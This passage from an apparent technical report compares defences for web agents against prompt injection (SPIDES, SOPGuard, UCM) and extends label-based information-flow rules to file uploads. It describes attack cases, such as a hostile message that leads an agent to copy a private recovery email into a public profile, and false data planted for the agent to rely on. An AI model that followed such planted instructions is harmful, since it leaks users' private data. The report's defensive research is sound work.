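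One of their test cases shows why the rules cover actions within a single site. A hostile message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into the public profile on the same network. SOPGuard, which compares only origins, never prompted the user, and the leak succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES let the agent type the address into the profile field but blocked the click on "Save changes" because the hostile message had influenced that click, so the leak failed every time.

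### The SPIDES tests

Zverev and colleagues built a closed network of 28 websites with 470 pages and labelled every element. They ran 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks on it with five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and repeated everything five times. Half of the attacks were meant to make the agent do something unauthorised, and half were meant to leak private data.

In 50 of the 56 attacks, the hostile text was an instruction. When it reached the model, the researchers replaced the model's reply with the attacker's chosen actions, as if the model had fully complied. In the other six, the attacker supplied false data for the agent to rely on. The results therefore measure what the defences stop when the model does not resist, and they overstate how often a current model would comply.

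| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 58% to 96% | about 58% to 91% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2% to 73.2% | about 58% to 93% |
| UCM | 4.6% to 6.8% | about 43% to 68% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1% to 86.1% |

The ranges run from the lowest to the highest result among the five models. SOPGuard does badly here partly because it was not designed to stop unauthorised purchases or leaks within one site.

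*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) introduces untrusted content masking (UCM), which hides untrusted parts of a page, as SPIDES does. If the agent needs something from them, a second model reads the hidden text and may answer only with yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. These answers can't contain instructions, and UCM stopped all 50 instruction attacks. The answers can still be false, however, and the six attacks that used false data had success rates of 43% to 63%, depending on the model.

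SPIDES also lowered the task completion rates of GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 by 5 to 11 percentage points compared with no defence. The two Claude Opus models completed slightly or clearly more tasks with SPIDES, because Anthropic's safety filters sometimes blocked the undefended agent when it saw login details or phishing messages, and SPIDES kept some of those out of its view. Each task cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 with SPIDES, against $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence.

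The zero in the table also depends on the user, whom Zverev and colleagues assumed would refuse every request that an attacker had influenced. Anthropic's testers fell far short of that. SPIDES hides planted instructions until the agent asks to see them, so many attacks should never reach an approval prompt, but real users would approve some of those that do. SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard.

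### Extending the rule to uploads

Zverev and colleagues left file upload out of their tests. They considered it irrelevant to their setting, and the undefended agent never used it on the 56 tasks. SPIDES does accept labelled documents from the user, such as notes or login details, so files can have labels in principle. The rest of this section is this report's own untested extension.

SPIDES's rules need changes to suit downloaded invoices. On a trusted site, SPIDES treats any element without a label as trusted and public, so if a portal added no labels, an agent could send its invoices to any site. A file downloaded through a login should instead start out private, readable by the user and the account it came from. The readers should be accounts rather than whole sites, because the company's books and those of the user's side business may be on the same accounting site.

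SPIDES also allows data to go to any site as long as nothing untrusted has influenced the action. That is reasonable against attackers, but it doesn't stop an agent from attaching the wrong payslip by mistake. The harness should therefore check the reader set for every file upload.

The requirement that everything be trusted is too strict in the other direction. The supplier wrote the invoice, so the file itself is untrusted, and every upload of a supplier's invoice would need approval. The user's own request can stand in for that approval if the harness turns it into a permission before the agent opens any page, as the separate upload decision requires. The resulting rule lets an upload go ahead without a prompt only if:

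1. the receiving account is in the file's reader set; and
2. either the file and the model's context are both trusted, or the upload matches a permission that the harness wrote from the user's request.

The invoice's reader set starts as the user and the company's account on the supplier's portal. The user asked for the invoice to go to the company's books, so the harness adds the account for those books. The payslip came from the employer's staff portal, and its reader set contains only the user and the user's account on that portal.

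| File | Destination | Reader set allows it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Company's books | Yes, and the request names it | Uploads without a prompt |
| Invoice | Side business's books on the same site | No | Asks |
| Invoice | Free conversion website | No | Asks or refuses |
| Summary of invoice and payslip | Company's books | No | Asks |

Suppose the user wants a summary of the month's paperwork, and the agent writes one from the invoice and the payslip. The sets combine like this:

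```
invoice   {user, supplier portal, company's books}
payslip   {user, staff portal}
summary   {user}
```

The user can read the summary, but the harness has to ask them before the agent sends it anywhere else. The summary is also untrusted because one of its sources is untrusted. Since the record lists both sources, the prompt can include the reason: "This summary includes data from your payslip. Send it to the company's books anyway?" A user who hadn't thought of the payslip could then have the agent rewrite the summary without it.

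Combining files doesn't always leave the user as the only permitted recipient. A list made from two suppliers' invoices can't go to either supplier's portal, so neither supplier sees the other's prices, but it can still go to the company's books if the user's request covers that.

The order of work matters, though. If the agent reads the payslip first and then writes a note about the invoice in the same session, the note gets the payslip's restrictions even if it doesn't mention the salary, because the harness can't determine what the model drew on. Uploading the invoice PDF itself is unaffected if the harness sends the stored bytes under a name it has chosen, because the model then can't add anything it has read to the upload.

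### Who supplies the labels

SPIDES relies on websites to label their own pages with attributes that Zverev and colleagues defined. If an unlabeled site is on the user's trusted list, SPIDES treats all its content as trusted and public, including reviews written by strangers. If the site isn't on the list, SPIDES treats its content as untrusted but still public. SPIDES therefore offers no protection against leaks of the user's data from a bank or portal that hasn't added labels.

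Nikolić and colleagues found that marking untrusted content takes little work. When they labelled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand, 15 to 30 rules per site covered every region that strangers could write in. They also removed all the text from a page and had a model infer the rules from its structure, so that planted text couldn't mislead the model. An attacker needs only one region that the rules miss, and the model missed 5.8% of the untrusted kinds of content on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab, though none on Reddit.

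Inferring reader sets, meaning who may see each piece of data, would probably be harder, because a page's layout often shows which parts are comments but rarely shows who may see an account balance. Downloaded files are easier because the harness can make them private by default without any help from the site, though the user then gets more prompts when sharing one.

### When everything needs approval

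Automatic changes only make labels stricter, so over a long session the context tends to become untrusted and readable only by the user. Almost every useful action then needs approval. SPIDES averaged 1.84 approvals per task, or about 92 over fifty tasks. Ordinary work might need fewer, because many of the test tasks were designed to move data between sites. But Anthropic's testers refused less often as the number of prompts increased, and the defence's guarantee, which depends on careful users, weakens when prompts wear them out.

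The simplest remedy is to start each task in a fresh context, but the agent then loses its memory of the previous one. Hiding data behind placeholders also helps, as long as the agent doesn't request the data. In the SPIDES tests, agents requested it between about one and three times per task, depending on the model. Asking the model which sources it used, as SOPGuard does, causes far fewer false alarms than attaching every origin in the history, but the harness then relies on an answer that an attacker would want the model to get wrong.

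Fixed-form answers in the style of UCM suit invoices well, because the agent could fill in the amount as a number and the due date as a date without reading the supplier's text. A forged invoice can still contain a wrong amount, so a harness should check the amount against the purchase order before allowing it in a payment.
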